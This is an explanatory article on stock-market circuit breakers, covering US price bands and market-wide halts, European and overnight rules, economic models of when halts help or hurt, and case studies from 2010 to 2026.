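The exchanges changed this in 2017. Other venues must now wait until the listing exchange has reopened the stock and the data feed has published a new band. The reopening auction also has price limits. In the example above, the first auction could set a price no lower than $36.10, which is 5% below the band where trading stopped. If there were still too many sellers at that price, the exchange would extend the pause by five minutes and lower the floor to about $34.20. It could repeat this until the orders balanced. The price can still fall as far as investors think it should,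 but in steps that give buyers time to notice.

According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment*, one supporter of these changes thought they would reduce confusion in volatile markets but complained that the rules for cancelling trades still did not match the price bands. An exchange could allow a trade as reasonable and then cancel it as clearly mistaken. In 2022 the exchanges largely stopped reviewing regular-hours trades that the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) price bands already covered, so blocking bad trades beforehand has replaced much of the cancelling afterward.

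### The market-wide halts

LULD applies to each stock separately, so it can't deal with a fall in the whole market. The SEC approved new market-wide halts on the same day in 2012 that it approved LULD, and they took effect in 2013. They are based on the S&P 500 instead of the Dow. The first halt now comes after a smaller fall from the previous close and lasts 15 minutes instead of up to an hour.

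| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15 minutes | No halt |
| 13% | 15 minutes | No halt |
| 20% | Rest of the day | Rest of the day |

Each of the first two levels can halt trading only once a day. If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, the levels today are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. If it falls to 5,580 at 10:12 a.m., all US stock trading stops until 10:27. If the index then recovers to 5,700 and drops to 5,580 again, trading continues unless it reaches 5,220. This keeps trading from stopping and restarting all day when the index hovers around a threshold.

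According to White & Case, the shorter halt was meant to give traders enough time to judge the decline and decide what to do, with less disruption than the longer halts. The late-day exemption shrank from the last 90 minutes of trading to the last 35, so a halt that begins just before 3:25 still leaves about 20 minutes of trading before the close.

The new rules would have stopped the market on 6 May 2010, when the S&P 500 fell about 8.5% from its previous close well before 3:25. The halt would probably have begun within about a minute of the low in the futures market. It could have prevented many of the one-cent trades that followed, but it would also have delayed the recovery by 15 minutes. The trigger is a 7% fall from the previous day's close, however fast it happens, so the halt would have come sooner after a bad morning than after a calm one.

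### How a stop reaches every venue

The United States has more than a dozen stock exchanges, as well as private trading venues and dealers. No regulator has a switch that turns them all off. Trading halts work because every venue receives the same data and has agreed in advance to obey the same rules.

Two data processors, one run by Nasdaq and the other by the Securities Industry Automation Corporation, collect trades and quotes from all the venues, then calculate and broadcast the LULD bands. Each venue programs its own computers to reject trades outside the bands. When a limit state lasts too long, the listing exchange declares a pause that also applies to trading in the stock on its competitors' systems. It notifies the processor, which passes the message to everyone else.

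Market-wide halts depend on a similar agreement. Schapiro said in 2010 that a single New York Stock Exchange rule set the thresholds, and that all other stock venues had agreed to stop trading when that rule required it. The futures exchanges had also agreed to stop trading stock futures. LULD is narrower and does not apply to options, so it can pause a stock without a matching price band stopping the stock's options.

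The shared data feed is also a weak point, since a processor that sends wrong prices would produce wrong bands everywhere. Under the UTP Plan, the agreement that governs data on Nasdaq-listed stocks, the listing exchange may choose to halt trading if the processor goes too long without supplying accurate prices. SEC rules separately require brokers to check their customers' orders before those orders reach an exchange.

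### Venue-by-venue halts in Europe

European regulators have left more to each exchange. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, has applied since January 2018. It requires each trading venue to be able to halt or restrict trading after a large, sudden price move, but the venue chooses its own thresholds and reports them to its national regulator. Many exchanges respond to such a move by switching the stock to an auction for a few minutes. This resembles the end of a US pause, but without the 15-second wait at the beginning.

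A halt on one European venue does not automatically stop trading in the same stock on the others. If the venue is important for that stock, it must inform its regulator, which can then coordinate a wider response with other regulators. This takes longer than an automated message between venues would. Europe also has no market-wide halt, in which a fall in one index stops trading in every stock.

The European approach lets each exchange set thresholds that suit the stocks it knows, and a faulty price on a small venue need not stop trading across the continent. But when one exchange halts trading, sellers can go to a venue that is still open. The European system differs from the US one partly because a single price band requires a single live record of trades, and the EU had no equivalent of the US data feed when it adopted MiFID II.

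### Overnight trading in 2026

The LULD Plan Operating Committee saw no need to adjust the daytime price bands after reviewing 2025, and the exchanges made no substantive changes to the plan that year. The committee had turned its attention to overnight trading. LULD applies only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., and the exchanges were preparing to stay open 23 hours a day, five days a week.

US stock markets launched overnight trading on the evening of Sunday 6 December 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (2026). The new session runs from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m. and mainly serves investors overseas. Some brokers and private venues already offered overnight trading, but it made up only 0.8% of all trading in the second quarter of 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026).

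With so few trades, a five-minute average would be a poor guide to a stock's value. Some stocks might not trade for hours. *Evolving Investor Protections for 24 Hour Trading* describes a poll in which the vast majority of respondents said that longer hours would require wider bands, a new way to calculate the reference price, or both.

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes the exchanges' overnight price bands, which stay fixed all night. They are based on two prices, the official close and the last sale of at least a standard-sized lot as of 7:45 p.m. The lower band is 20% below the lower price, and the upper band is 20% above the higher one. If a stock closes at $40 and its last such sale is at $42, it can trade overnight between $32.00 and $50.40. For stocks that close at $1 or more, each band must also be at least $3 from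 its reference price, so a stock whose two prices are both $10 can trade between $7 and $13. Leveraged funds have proportionally wider bands.

Hitting a band overnight does not trigger an automatic pause. The listing exchange can halt the stock if, for example, orders keep arriving outside the band, so the decision to stop trading is back with people at the hours when the fewest are watching. A halted stock stays shut until the overnight session ends, because the SEC reasoned that it would be better for trading to resume when more buyers and sellers were present. The exchanges call this arrangement a first phase and plan to propose permanent rules once they have data on overnight trading.

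The bands end at 4:00 a.m. because companies often publish results before the market opens, and the exchanges wanted prices to react to them. LULD bands apply overnight and during the regular day, but not between 4:00 and 9:30 a.m. or from the 4:00 p.m. close until 8:00 p.m.

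## In theory, when does a halt calm a crash and when does it speed one up?

Regulators wrote these rules hoping that a halt would bring buyers back. Economists have tested that idea with mathematical models since the 1987 crash, and their answers differ mostly because they make different assumptions about what goes wrong when prices plunge. A halt can bring back willing buyers who stay away because trading itself has become risky. But if the market was working well, a halt only stops people from trading, and the prospect of one may make them sell sooner. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy surveyed this work and concluded that halts are harmful in most models, because prices can't reflect all the available information while trading is restricted.

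### Buyers who don't know what they will pay

In *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*, Greenwald and Stein (1991) traced crashes to a weakness in the orders traders use. With a market order, the buyer learns the price only afterwards. A limit order caps the price, but the buyer has to choose the cap without knowing how many others are buying or selling. In an ideal market, everyone could adjust their orders to both the price and the number of other traders, and a single price would balance supply and demand. Actual prices stay close to that price when orders are small, but a large enough burst of selling can push them far from it.

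Suppose a buyer thinks a stock is worth $10.00 and sees it trading at $9.50. On a calm day her order fills at about that price, and she expects to gain 50 cents a share. In a rush of orders, hers is equally likely to fill at $8.70 or $10.30. Her average gain is still 50 cents, but she now has an even chance of losing 30 cents, so she may buy less or wait. When many buyers do the same, the price falls further and becomes even harder to predict.

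Greenwald and Stein call this uncertainty transactional risk. A halt can reduce it by showing the imbalance between buy and sell orders and ending in an auction, so buyers who stayed away know roughly what they will pay. In her review of this research for the Government Office for Science, *The impact of circuit breakers on market outcomes*, the economist Lucy Ackert quotes their view that a circuit breaker should aim "to stimulate value-buyer responsiveness". Value buyers buy when they think the price is too low.

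In this model, a halt would do little if nobody could see the waiting orders. Buyers may also fail to use the time. Goldstein and Kavajecz found in *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements* (2000) that when the market halted in October 1997, traders who normally post limit orders stayed inactive or withdrew.

### Price limits as insurance

Kodres and O'Brien (1994), in *The Existence of Pareto-Superior Price Limits*, studied a related risk in futures markets, that the price may change between a trader's decision to trade and the trade itself. No contract insures traders against this risk, but a price limit can partly do so, even when real news is moving the price.

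A farmer might decide to sell wheat futures, and a miller to buy them, when the price is $200 a tonne. Before their orders execute, a harvest report moves the fair price to either $180 or $220. With a 5% price limit, they trade at $190 or $210 instead. The farmer gives up $10 a tonne if the price rises and saves $10 if it falls, while the miller does the opposite. Neither knows beforehand which way the price will move, so both may prefer the limit.

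This works only if both still want to trade at the limit price. Kodres and O'Brien found that a limit could benefit some traders without hurting any others only if everyone was hedging, as the farmer and miller are, or at least wanted the same side of the trade at both limits. A speculator who would buy at $190 and sell at $210 doesn't meet this condition. The result concerns limits within which trading continues, so it supports price bands such as LULD's more directly than it supports halts.

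### Selling because others might sell

A market can also suffer something like a bank run. *Circuit Breakers and Market Runs* (Draus and Van Achter, 2012) models investors who may later have to sell an asset to raise cash, and who know that the market can absorb only so many sales at once. An investor who expects others to sell today therefore sells today too, to avoid a worse price tomorrow, so a run can begin before anyone needs the money.

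A circuit breaker can prevent a run by making investors wait until they know whether they need cash. Whether it does depends on how tight the price limit is and how much investors expect to lose if they have to sell later.

| Price limit | Expected loss from a later need for cash | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Very loose | Any | The halt never triggers, and the run goes ahead. |
| Tight | Small | Few people sell early. If they all need cash later, the halt locks them out, and fear of this may lead some to sell early after all. |
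| Intermediate | Large | Early selling triggers the halt, so people trade later and only if they need cash. |
| Very tight | Large | The halt triggers both early and late, and nobody can trade. |

Only the third case gives the best possible result. Choosing the right limit is harder in practice because a regulator who sees heavy selling can't tell how many sellers need cash now and how many are trying to get ahead of the others. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, concluded that the limit should be loose if investors probably need cash now, so that they can get it. If they are more likely to need it later, a tight limit can stop the premature selling.

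Bongaerts and colleagues also found that a tight limit can backfire. People who might need cash later, but probably won't, normally do better not to sell early, because they may accept a low price for no reason. A tight limit stops the price from falling very far, which reduces what they could lose by selling early and tempts more of them to do it. Bongaerts and colleagues think this fits the failure of China's short-lived circuit breaker.

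### Trading early to beat the halt

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, gave an early account of how a halt could cause the price swings it was meant to prevent. Some people have to trade, for example to meet a payment. If they fear that a halt will stop them, they trade earlier, when fewer buyers are available.

Suppose two funds plan to sell 1,000 shares each, one at 2:00 p.m. and the other at 3:00 p.m. Each sale would lower the price by 1%, and new buyers would bring it back up between the two sales. If trading halts after a 1.5% fall, neither sale triggers a halt. But if the second fund also sells at 2:00 because it worries about a halt, the price falls by 2% and triggers one.

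Subrahmanyam also considered a stock that trades in a large market and a smaller, less liquid one, with a circuit breaker that halts trading in both. Some traders move to the smaller market, which becomes more liquid and more volatile, while the large market becomes less liquid and less volatile. A regulator who looked only at the large market might conclude that the rule had calmed trading, when some of the volatility had moved to the smaller market.

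### How the prospect of a halt lowers prices

In Subrahmanyam's model, some people need to trade for reasons the model does not explain. Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, instead worked out how much each investor would choose to hold as a halt approached. They assumed trading worked perfectly until the halt, with no missing buyers and no uncertainty about what price an order would get.

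In their model, two groups of investors trade a stock over a single day. The stock makes one payment at the end of the day, and news about the payment's size arrives continuously. The optimists, who own 90% of the wealth, judge the news correctly. The pessimists own the other 10% and initially value the stock 2% lower. If the price falls 5% from the open, the market closes for the rest of the day.

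The disagreement leads to trading. The optimists borrow money to buy extra stock, and the pessimists sell short. Without a circuit breaker, the model's formula for holdings implies that the optimists start the day with stock worth about three times their own wealth. The price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by wealth:

price = 1 ÷ (optimists' share of wealth ÷ their valuation + pessimists' share ÷ their valuation)

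If the optimists value the stock at $100 and the pessimists at $98, the price is 1 ÷ (0.9/100 + 0.1/98), or about $99.80.

Suppose the market is about to close. Nobody will be able to sell until the end of the day, and the stock could in principle lose almost all of its value by then. An investor who borrowed to buy it might then be unable to repay the loan, so the optimists sell everything they bought with borrowed money. A short seller faces the same danger if the price rises, so the pessimists buy back the shares they owe.

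The optimists can now hold only the stock they can pay for themselves. The pessimists must put all their wealth into the rest, and they will do so only if the price falls to their own valuation, which is $98 if the market closes right at the start. The price then falls by $1.80 without any bad news, even though the pessimists own only a tenth of the wealth.

Investors expect this, so the price starts to drop before it reaches the threshold. Bad news lowers the price both by reducing the expected payment and by bringing the closure nearer. A quarter of the way through the day, the price can be up to 1.2% lower than after the same news without a circuit breaker. Volatility, measured here as the typical size of a day's price change, peaks at about 3.2% without a circuit breaker but reaches 6% at the threshold with one. The effect weakens as the day goes on, because a later closure is shorter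 and gives the two groups less to disagree about. With a quarter of the day left, the price gap is at most 0.3% and volatility peaks at 4.5%.

Greater volatility makes the price more likely to reach the threshold within the next 10 or 30 minutes. This is known as the magnet effect, in which traders hurry their orders as a halt nears and so move the price towards the threshold. Prices from before a circuit breaker existed don't reflect this behaviour, so a regulator who uses them to estimate how often it will trigger may set the threshold too tight.

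The circuit breaker has some benefits even in this model. It makes gaps of more than 6% between the day's highest and lowest price less common, although gaps of 4.5% to 6% become more common. Fewer extreme falls could mean fewer forced sales by investors who have borrowed. The closure also limits how much investors with mistaken beliefs lose by trading. In the paper's journal version, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) found that a circuit breaker could raise or lower overall welfare.

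The larger numbers probably overstate the effect of a US market-wide halt, which lasts only 15 minutes at the first two levels. When Chen and colleagues considered a short halt, the price did not have to fall as far, because investors expected to trade again soon. If the optimists have enough money of their own to hold all the stock without borrowing, a circuit breaker can instead raise the price and lower volatility.

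The model leaves out the problem that Greenwald and Stein's halt solves, so it doesn't refute their argument. It measures the harm a halt does without most of the possible benefits. Chen and colleagues similarly describe it as a benchmark to which others can add market imperfections.

### The magnet effect, worked through

Suppose an investor holds an index fund worth $101 a share, bought partly with a loan, and a fall to $100 would trigger a 15-minute market halt. She can sell now, accepting 20 cents less per share because the market is nervous, or she can wait.

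After a halt, the fund is equally likely to reopen at $99 or $101. At $99, her lender would sell her shares in a hurry, costing her an extra $2 a share. If trading never stopped, she could avoid this by selling on the way down. Being locked in therefore costs her an average of $1 a share. She should sell now if the chance of a halt is above 20%, because her expected loss from being locked in would then be more than 20 cents a share.

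If the price moves randomly with no trend, the chance that it reaches the trigger within a given time is approximately

*p* = 2Φ(−*d* / (*σ*√*t*))

Here *d* is the distance to the trigger, *σ* is daily volatility and *t* is the time as a fraction of the trading day. Ten minutes is 10/390 of a US trading day. Φ gives the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below the number in brackets.

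| Fund price | Daily volatility | Chance of a halt within 10 minutes | Average cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $101.00 | 3% | 4% | 4 cents | Wait |
| $100.50 | 3% | 30% | 30 cents | Sell |
| $101.00 | 6% | 30% | 30 cents | Sell |

At first she waits. If someone else's large sale then lowers the price to $100.50, she sells too, which brings the price closer to $100 and gives the next holder more reason to sell. She also sells if volatility rises to 6%, the level at the threshold in the model by Chen and colleagues, even if the price stays at $101. Without the prospect of a halt, she would have waited in all three cases.

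An investor with no loan and no payment to make would lose little from 15 minutes without trading, so they have no reason to hurry. The strength of the magnet effect therefore depends on how many people have borrowed or face a deadline, and on how long they expect the halt to last.

### When a pause helps

A halt is most useful when prices have fallen because buyers are missing. Draus and Van Achter argue that if the cause is bad news, a halt only postpones the fall, and uncertainty about the new price may cause panic when trading resumes. The insurance Kodres and O'Brien describe is an exception, but it requires traders who are mostly hedging.

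A fall in price looks the same whether a market is disorderly or adjusting properly, so a trigger based on price will sometimes stop a proper adjustment. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article from MIT's business school, Vereckey reports that Chen advises regulators to look for more direct evidence of disorder. One such sign on 6 May 2010 was that buy orders in the E-mini nearly disappeared.

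For a halt to calm a crash, there must also be buyers who can return before trading restarts. Five seconds may be enough for trading programs, but not for firms that need to raise more money. A longer halt gives more buyers time to return, but it also makes being locked in more costly, which gives traders a stronger incentive to sell before the halt.

If faulty orders caused the fall, a halt has to last until they stop to calm the market. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) describes a computer simulation in which a halt prevents a large price swing because the periods of mistaken orders and stop-loss selling continue to elapse while the market is closed. Real programs may resume selling after the halt, as the big seller's program did in 2010.

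A halt also works better if traders can't easily see it coming or gain by acting before it. Draus and Van Achter mention a later paper by Subrahmanyam (1995) that suggests making halts random. But a market maker who might be locked in at any moment may post fewer bids all day. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes a trigger based on volatility instead of price, which reduces the magnet effect in its model.

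The Chicago exchange's Stop Logic largely avoids this problem, because other traders can't see the stop-loss orders that trigger it and a five-second pause does most people almost no harm. The market-wide halt is easier to anticipate, because anyone can calculate the 7% threshold the evening before, and it locks investors in for 15 minutes.

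## What happened when the halts were triggered?

LULD had its first severe test on Monday 24 August 2015. Share prices had fallen around the world overnight, and E-mini futures hit their 5% limit before the New York market opened. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces the summary of an SEC staff research note on that morning. SPY, the fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2% below Friday's close and was down 7.8% by 9:35. By 9:40 it had risen back above its opening price, and it ended the day down 4.2%.

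Many securities did much worse. Between 9:30 and 9:45, shares in more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell to at least 10% below Friday's close. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), a report by New York Stock Exchange staff, attributes part of the selling to small investors' market orders. In the first half hour, such orders accounted for 6.5 times as many shares on the exchange as in July. Many had probably started as stop-loss orders. One financial adviser told InvestmentNews that stop-loss orders he had set 15% down were filled at losses of 30% (*SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 2016).

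LULD paused trading 1,278 times that day, compared with 39 times on a typical day. Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded products, which are mostly ETFs. The SEC counted 1,058 pauses in 327 of these products, while the other 80% had none, according to InvestmentNews.

### Funds that paused again and again

On NYSE Arca, the main listing exchange for ETFs, 79 securities paused five times or more. One was a fund that holds the less volatile stocks in the S&P 500:

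| Pause began | Trading reopened | Time until the next pause |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30:35 | 9:36:00 | 15 seconds |
| 9:36:15 | 9:42:00 | 15 seconds |
| 9:42:15 | 9:48:00 | 15 seconds |
| 9:48:15 | 9:54:00 | 32 seconds |
| 9:54:32 | 10:00:00 | |

A limit state lasts 15 seconds, so the fund must have hit its price band almost as soon as it reopened, three times in a row. Each time, traders immediately moved away from the price the auction had set. The fund was open for 77 seconds in nearly half an hour.

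About 60% of the pauses on August 24, 2015 came while prices were rising, which Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump*, took as a hint that the SEC would reconsider whether the bands should be symmetrical. The main cause was a rule that doubled the width of the bands until 9:45. A large ETF that opened at $40 could drop 10%, to $36, before it reached the lower edge of its band. If it then traded near $36 for a few minutes, the reference price followed it down. At 9:45 the band narrowed to 5%, and the fund could rise only to $37.80 before it hit the upper edge. A market maker quoted by Wilson and colleagues described the effect as "'elevator down' at the open and 'stairs up' at 9:45". They found that 88% of the pauses on rising prices came after the bands had narrowed.

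### Why the funds lost touch with their shares

An ETF's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because market makers arbitrage between the two, just as traders do between futures and stocks. To do this when the fund is too cheap, they need to know what the underlying shares are worth and be able to sell them short.

On 24 August they often could do neither. The New York Stock Exchange opens some stocks by hand on volatile days, and by 9:35 it had opened only 38% of the S&P 500 companies it lists. LULD had paused others. A separate rule restricted short sales in more than 2,000 securities that had fallen sharply. Some firms' own risk controls also shut down their trading programs, because a fund trading far below the value of the shares it held looked like a data error.

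As in 2010, market makers worried about cancelled trades. Suppose a firm bought 100 shares of a fund at $96.00 and resold them at $96.10, for a profit of $10. If the exchange cancelled only the purchase after the fund had returned to $103, the firm would have to spend $10,300 to replace shares it had sold for $9,610. At 9:35, market makers did not yet know that exchanges would cancel very few trades.

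The late openings can't be the whole explanation. QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, holds no shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and all its stocks opened at 9:30. It still traded well below the value of its holdings until 9:37. Wilson and colleagues argue from this that their exchange's slow openings were at most a secondary cause. They had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but QQQ is good evidence for it.

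In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, SEC economists Gerig and Murphy (2016) compared 231 ETFs that paused with 695 that did not. The quarter of funds whose trading volume had jumped most compared with earlier Mondays were seven times as likely to pause as the quarter whose volume had jumped least. Funds in the quarter whose order books had thinned most were five times as likely to pause as those in the quarter whose books had thinned least. The strongest predictor was how closely a fund usually moved with the S&P 500. The quarter that followed the index most closely were 21 times as likely to pause as the quarter that followed it least, probably because investors who wanted to get out of US stocks quickly sold these funds first. A fund's size and its usual trading volume in dollars made no consistent difference to whether it paused.

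### The market-wide halt that a stale index prevented

The shares in the S&P 500 fell by about 8% that morning, but the market-wide halt did not trigger because the published index fell by only 5.2%. The index provider generally used prices from each stock's listing exchange, so it used Friday's closing price for every New York stock that had not yet opened there, even though those stocks were already trading at lower prices elsewhere. The published index did not catch up until about 9:42, when the market was recovering.

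The provider later switched to prices from all exchanges. It is unclear whether a halt at 9:35 would have helped. It might have kept some investors from selling at the bottom, but it would also have interrupted a recovery that took only five minutes.

### How the reopening rules changed

The 2017 rules that made other venues wait for the listing exchange and a new band were a response to that morning. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twelfth Amendment* (2016) describes another gap that the rules closed. If a stock reopened with no bids or no offers, there was no price on which to base a new band, and the first trade in the next five minutes could take place at any price. Exchanges also didn't have to wait for the data processor to send new bands. On 24 August, 4,059 trades in 453 securities took place outside the bands just after an opening or reopening.

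The changes, which the SEC approved that January, also let other venues resume trading after at least ten minutes if the listing exchange has a technical fault. The price band is then set around the price at which trading stopped, and is three times its usual width for the first 30 seconds. Under another amendment, the first reference price for a stock with no opening trade is now the previous close, instead of the midpoint between an opening bid and offer that might be very far apart. Wilson and colleagues expected this amendment to prevent 80% to 90% of spurious pauses. The doubled bands at the opening were removed in February 2020.

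Some evidence suggests that longer auctions helped. When trading reopened after the market-wide halts of March 2020, NYSE Arca and Cboe could extend an auction that had too many orders on one side, but Nasdaq could not yet do so. Funds listed on NYSE Arca and Cboe were less likely to pause again within 30 minutes. Funds on different exchanges may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the problem in 2015, when auctions ended before they reached a stable price.

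### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide halt at the start of 2016, triggered by moves in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. A 5% move from the previous close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

The index fell 5% on Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year. During the halt that followed, investors prepared to sell before a second halt could lock them in, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). When trading resumed, volumes rose to their highest of the day, and after seven minutes the index was down 7%.

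The halts came sooner on Thursday. Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016) reports that the first came at 9:42 a.m. Trading had closed for the day by about 10:00. Excluding the 15-minute halt, the market was open for 14 minutes, only about two of them after the reopening. The World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016) describes this as China's shortest trading day on record.

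That evening the regulator withdrew the rule. Its spokesman said the circuit breaker was "not the main reason for the market slump" but that its harm had outweighed its benefit, according to Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies, reported that Shanghai share prices had by then fallen 12% since the end of December.

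China set its two thresholds only two percentage points apart. The US thresholds were similarly close in October 1997, when the Dow reached the second only 24 minutes after the first halt. The first and second US thresholds are now six percentage points apart.

### Four halts in March 2020

The US market-wide halt did not trigger again until the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator reviewed what happened in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021). All four halts were at the first level, a 7% fall in the S&P 500:

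| Date in March 2020 | Halt began | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Thursday 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Monday 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12.2% | 12% |
| Wednesday 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The halts mostly worked. All of the more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading in time, and every S&P 500 stock had reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The main weakness was the link to the futures market. The Chicago exchange did not receive the stock market's automatic halt messages, so its staff joined a conference call and stopped trading by hand. This took about a minute each time, during which roughly 4,400 contracts were traded. Options exchanges later cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts had begun.

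The halts did not stop the falls. On each of the four days, the index later went below the level at which trading had stopped. But unlike in a flash crash, investors were learning that much of the economy was about to close, and a halt that had kept prices up would have prevented them from reflecting that news. It is fairer to judge the halts by whether trading became more orderly.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the four market-wide halts in March 2020 calmed the market. Second-to-second price changes were large before the halts, but soon after trading reopened they shrank to about the level of other days in those turbulent weeks. Buyers were also still present. On the three mornings with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together were on average about as large as an ordinary opening auction in January. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a study of the same halts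 by the World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, found that returns on average stabilised and selling pressure eased once trading resumed, according to a summary at DerivSource.

Both studies come from exchanges, which run the halts. A more serious weakness is that three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, when trading is normally most volatile. Price changes usually shrink as the morning goes on, with or without a halt. The fourth halt is a better test because it came at midday, after a two-hour slide. After that halt, the index fell almost three more percentage points before it recovered.

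The review did lead to two useful changes in the futures market. On the first three days, E-mini futures had hit their 5% overnight limit before stocks opened, so nobody could tell from the futures whether stocks would open 6% or 10% down. The Chicago exchange widened the limit to 7%. After a market-wide halt, it also began reopening futures five minutes before stocks, so that stock traders have a current futures price.

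The United States had no further market-wide halts through the end of 2025. It came closest that April, when the S&P 500 lost 6% in one day during the sell-off over President Trump's tariffs. Indonesia's stock exchange halted trading for 30 minutes that month, when its main index opened about 9% down on the first trading day after a long holiday. The exchange had just raised its threshold for a halt from 5% to 8%.

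### Pauses set off by bad data

On 3 June 2024 the halting system itself malfunctioned. The processor that calculates price bands for stocks listed in New York began publishing faulty ones, apparently because of a software update, and trading paused in about 40 securities. Class A shares of Berkshire Hathaway, which had closed at over $600,000 each, appeared at $185.10. The processor's operators switched to a backup site that still ran the older software, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled the mistaken Berkshire trades.

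Nothing had happened to the companies or to the demand for their shares. Every venue takes its price bands from the same source, so the error halted trading in these stocks on all of them. In Berkshire's case, it also let through the kind of trade that the bands exist to block. Trades still had to be cancelled afterwards as a last resort, although LULD had largely replaced that practice.

### Did traders rush to beat the halts?

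Ordinary volatility could explain part of what happened in China, which looks like the textbook case of the magnet effect. The formula in the previous section gives a market with 3% daily volatility and most of the day left about a 49% chance of falling another two percentage points, and about a 4% chance of falling another six. The Chinese market would therefore often have fallen from the first threshold to the second even if traders had not rushed to sell before a halt.

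The speed of the fall is harder to explain by volatility alone. Even assuming daily volatility of 6% and a four-hour trading day, the chance of a fall of two percentage points within a given seven minutes is about 5%, and within two minutes it is far below 1%. Fear of being locked in would produce such a fall, but so would bad news if sell orders piled up during the 15-minute halt and all reached the market at once.

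Researchers who examined the Chinese data disagree:

| Study | What it examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Wong, Kong and Li, *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* | Returns on the index and on individual stocks | A magnet effect in both |
| Jian, Zhu and colleagues (2020), *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* | Index futures just before a halt | No change in volatility or in the chance of a fall, but sudden price jumps became more likely |
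| *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* | Trading between the two thresholds | No magnet effect |
| Kim, Suardi and Zhao, *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* | Price discovery, and spillovers between two classes of Chinese shares | The halts delayed price discovery and added to volatility |

These findings conflict less than they seem to, since a price can move sharply more often without falling more often. But they all come from the same two days. *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order-driven markets* (Xiang and Lu, 2023) used more than 30 million observations of trading in individual firms, all from only four triggers. Millions of trades from one panic can show in detail how it unfolded, but not how often circuit breakers cause panics.

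In the United States, the evidence for a magnet effect comes mainly from what traders say. Market makers told Wilson and colleagues that on 24 August 2015 they bid less partly because they feared a market-wide halt would leave them stuck with what they had bought. This is closely related to the magnet effect, because when buyers withdraw as a halt approaches, the price falls faster even if no seller hurries. In 2016, a subcommittee advising the SEC cited China and recommended raising the first US threshold from 7% back to 10%.

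The MWCB Working Group rejected that advice after March 2020. It noted that the S&P 500 fell 6.07% on 11 March without continuing to 7%, and that after each of the four halts the index's decline settled between 7% and 13%, with no sign of being pulled toward either threshold. The only person who had served on both bodies agreed with the Working Group.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. A magnet effect would show up as faster selling just before the threshold, and where the price finally settles is a poor measure of that. On 16 March the market crossed 7% one second after the opening, so selling had no time to speed up. The market approached the threshold gradually only on 18 March. Still, a first halt that lasts 15 minutes, with the next threshold six points away, gives most investors little reason to panic, and the American record is consistent with that. China's second halt closed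 the market until the next day. The equivalent US halt, at 20%, has never been triggered, and the group drew no conclusion about it.

### What would have happened without a halt?

Most claims that a halt worked are based on comparing the market before and after it. This can mislead, because pauses happen only at extreme moments, which usually pass anyway. Suppose a stock's price moves by four cents a second just before a pause and by one cent a second afterwards. If the prices of similar stocks that never paused slowed just as much, the pause made no difference to the slowdown.

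SEC economists Moise and Flaherty (2017) found in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events* that after an LULD pause, prices tended to return to within the band that had applied before it. They took this as a sign that many pauses occur when bids run out for a moment, which is when a pause should help most. But the prices might have returned anyway, as Accenture's did in about a minute in 2010.

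Moise and Flaherty compared LULD with the earlier single-stock pilot and found that pauses became rarer in the large stocks of Tier 1 and more common in Tier 2. They used the number of cancelled trades as a rough count of obvious errors, and it did not fall overall. That is disappointing for a system designed to block bad trades in advance, although trades are also cancelled for reasons unrelated to price. The two systems also ran in different years, and the markets may have changed for other reasons.

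A better method is to compare halts with similar periods when trading continued. *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (Lee, Ready and Seguin, 1994) did this for halts in single stocks during 1988. It matched each halt with a "pseudohalt", a period of the same length and at the same time of day when a stock's price had moved by a similar amount but trading continued. On the first full trading day after the real halts, volume was 230% higher than after the pseudohalts, and volatility was 50% to 115% higher. The extra volatility faded within hours, while the extra volume lasted into the third day.

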